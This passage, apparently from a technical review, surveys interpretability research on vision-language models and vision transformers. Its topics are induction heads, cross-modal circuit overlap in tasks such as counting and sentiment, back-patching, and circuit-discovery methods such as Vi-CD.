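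With rotary position encodings (RoPE), both heads were less distinct and the model needed more diverse data. This is probably because the experiment was small, since Llama-3-8B also uses RoPE and has very strong induction heads.

Huang and colleagues report that the same account holds in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Its previous-token and induction heads largely overlap with those of its language backbone, and switching them off lowers its accuracy in learning from examples. This is the most direct evidence that a VLM reuses induction heads from text. However, each item in the small models is a single vector, whereas an image in a VLM spans many tokens. Before an induction head can match two pictures, other heads must condense each picture into one or a few tokens, and the two-layer circuit doesn't explain how they do this.

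Work on speech suggests that such reuse can be partial. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) scored the heads of SpiritLM, which processes both speech and text, for prefix matching. The top 50 heads for speech and the top 50 for text had 25 in common. Masking either set of 50 substantially reduced learning from examples, while masking random heads had little effect.

Real VLMs learn less from pictures than from text. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, presented the same puzzles as text and as images. Each puzzle contains one object with an unusual colour and one with an unusual shape, and the examples show which of the two properties to report. Four examples raised Gemma-3-12B's accuracy from 49.4% to 91.4% with text, but only from 44.6% to 72.9% with images.

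In the middle layers, the label of each example attended to the correct object in its picture, even when the model's answer was wrong. But the last token of the prompt hardly attended to the labels until later layers, when the labels' attention had become diffuse again. Wang and Li conclude that the model infers the task from the examples but does not reliably apply it to the new picture.

To test whether the attention to objects matters, they forced attention to spread evenly over the image tokens. Accuracy in Gemma-3-12B fell to 50.6%, not far above its level without examples. In Gemma-3-27B it fell to zero, far below its own level without examples, so the intervention can also damage the model in other ways. An induction head alone could not solve these puzzles, because the right answer may be a colour that appears in none of the example labels, which leaves nothing to copy.

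A VLM can also benefit from examples without comparing the pictures. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) analysed attention in seven VLMs that wrote captions and found that they focused mainly on the text of the examples. According to *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), it remains contested whether current VLMs truly learn from images in context, since copying answers or following the majority label can produce similar gains. An induction head that matches words in the question with words in an example would produce this kind of copying. To show that a head matches images, one would keep the text fixed, change which example's picture resembles the query image, and check whether the head's attention moves to that example's label.

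### The same task in text and in images

A finding about language models can carry over to vision in three ways. A method for finding circuits may work on image models, an image model may perform the same kind of operation as a language model, or a VLM may use the same heads for text and images. The position indices that Assouel and colleagues found are evidence of a shared kind of operation, because they resemble the "binding IDs" that language models use to track which properties belong together. The study doesn't show that the same heads handle both. Huang and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B is about the heads themselves.

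In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared whole circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. They prepared five tasks in matching text and image forms: counting, arithmetic, spatial order, factual recall and sentiment. In the counting task, for example, the model counts bananas in either a picture or a list of words.

For each version, they estimated how much each attention head and each feed-forward neuron at each token position affects the answer. They then looked for the smallest set of components that preserves most of the model's performance. The measure is faithfulness,

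(c − e) / (f − e)

where f is the score difference between the correct answer and a wrong one in the full model, e is the difference after replacing every component's activation, and c is the difference when only the circuit stays intact. With f = 10, e = 0 and c = 8, the faithfulness is 0.8, which was the threshold for a sufficient circuit.

They divided each circuit by the part of the prompt where its components operate. The overlap in the table is the IoU of the two sets of components, adjusted so that chance overlap counts as zero. The last column shows the effect of replacing one part of the image circuit with the corresponding part of the text circuit, or the reverse.

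| Part of the prompt | Overlap | Result of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Image, or the text that replaces it | near 0% | no better than random components |
| Question | 12% | little loss |
| Last token | 38% | little loss |

The average overlap was 18%. These figures are the mean of separate overlaps for heads and neurons, so the overlap for heads alone could be higher or lower. They are also IoUs, which are lower than the share of each set that is in both. For two sets of equal size, an IoU of 38% means that about 55% of each set is in both.

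Nikankin and colleagues conclude that different components process the question and produce the answer in the two modalities, but in equivalent ways. The exchanges support this, but if the few components common to both circuits account for most of the circuits' performance, an exchange would succeed even if the other components had different functions. Removing the common components before the exchange would test this. The result for the image itself is clearer, because the components that process it cannot replace those that process the equivalent text.

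The low overlap doesn't necessarily conflict with the report that VLMs reuse induction heads. Researchers select those heads, a small group, for one behaviour, whereas these circuits include everything that affects an answer. The same head also counts separately in these circuits at different positions in the question.

The comparison also suggested why VLMs are less accurate with images than with text. As image tokens pass through the backbone, their vectors become more similar to those of the equivalent text, but mostly in later layers, after information from them has moved to other tokens. Nikankin and colleagues therefore ran the model once, recorded the image tokens' vectors in later layers, and inserted them into earlier layers during a second run. This back-patching raised accuracy on image tasks by an average of 4.6 percentage points and closed about 32% of the gap with text.

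The gains varied widely. Pixtral-12B improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, while Qwen2-VL-7B improved by only 0.3 points on factual recall. Without Pixtral's sentiment result, the average gain would be about 3.7 points. The researchers chose the best pair of layers from many, which tends to inflate a gain unless the choice is made using separate prompts. As a control, they applied the procedure to text prompts, where the gain was smaller in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation that images benefit from becoming more text-like sooner, although text accuracy also started higher and so had less room to improve.

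### Finding circuits inside vision transformers

Circuit discovery can also work in a ViT with no language model attached, but researchers have had to adapt it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of DINOv2, CLIP and a ViT trained with labels, then traced which features in one layer affect which features in the next. Averaged across circuit sizes, faithfulness was 94.1% in the label-trained ViT, 85.1% in DINOv2 and 82.3% in CLIP, compared with 64.9%, 58.9% and 50.7% for the earlier method without adaptation. Most of the improvement came from correcting the gradients, whose noise in ViTs makes estimates of a feature's effect unreliable.

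One circuit in a vision transformer detects curves by combining line detectors, which in turn depend on colour contrasts. Researchers had found almost the same sequence in InceptionV1, an older convolutional image model, so the closest match to this circuit comes from an image model rather than a language model.

Another circuit showed that the ViT used graffiti as evidence for the class "freight car". In a test of seven classes with such misleading cues, removing the responsible feature raised the model's score for telling the real object from the cue alone from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance, and hardly changed overall accuracy. The circuits therefore capture something the model uses. But the method averages each feature over all patches and skips the attention modules, so it cannot show which head moved the information or where the information came from.

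*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) keeps the heads as separate parts of the circuit. Its method, Vi-CD, treats heads and feed-forward blocks as nodes and the information passed between them as edges. It compares each photograph with a version in which another model has painted over the main object. It replaces the signal on one edge at a time with the signal from the altered photograph, and discards the edge if the score for the correct class barely changes.

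Żukowska and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the edges in a ViT-B were enough for near-perfect accuracy on a given class. The best method they adapted from language models needed about ten times as many. Circuits found for the same class with different photographs shared only 60% to 80% of their combined edges. They interpret this as redundancy, meaning that several overlapping circuits can do the same job, but the selection of edges may also depend partly on the sample of photographs.

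The circuits can be used to change a model's behaviour. In OpenCLIP, Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that respond to misleading words added to a photograph. Suppressing the words' effect in these circuits reduced the success rate of attacks using large text from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Doing the same in random circuits of equal size did not have this effect.

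Vi-CD in its present form cannot identify an induction circuit, because it merges the inputs of all heads in a layer into a single node to save computation. It can show, for example, that an offset head in layer 2 affects the attention step in layer 5, but not which head in layer 5 uses the information, or whether that head uses it to decide where to attend. A search for induction would have to keep these inputs separate, at least for the few heads that pass a behavioural test such as the one with repeated random patches.
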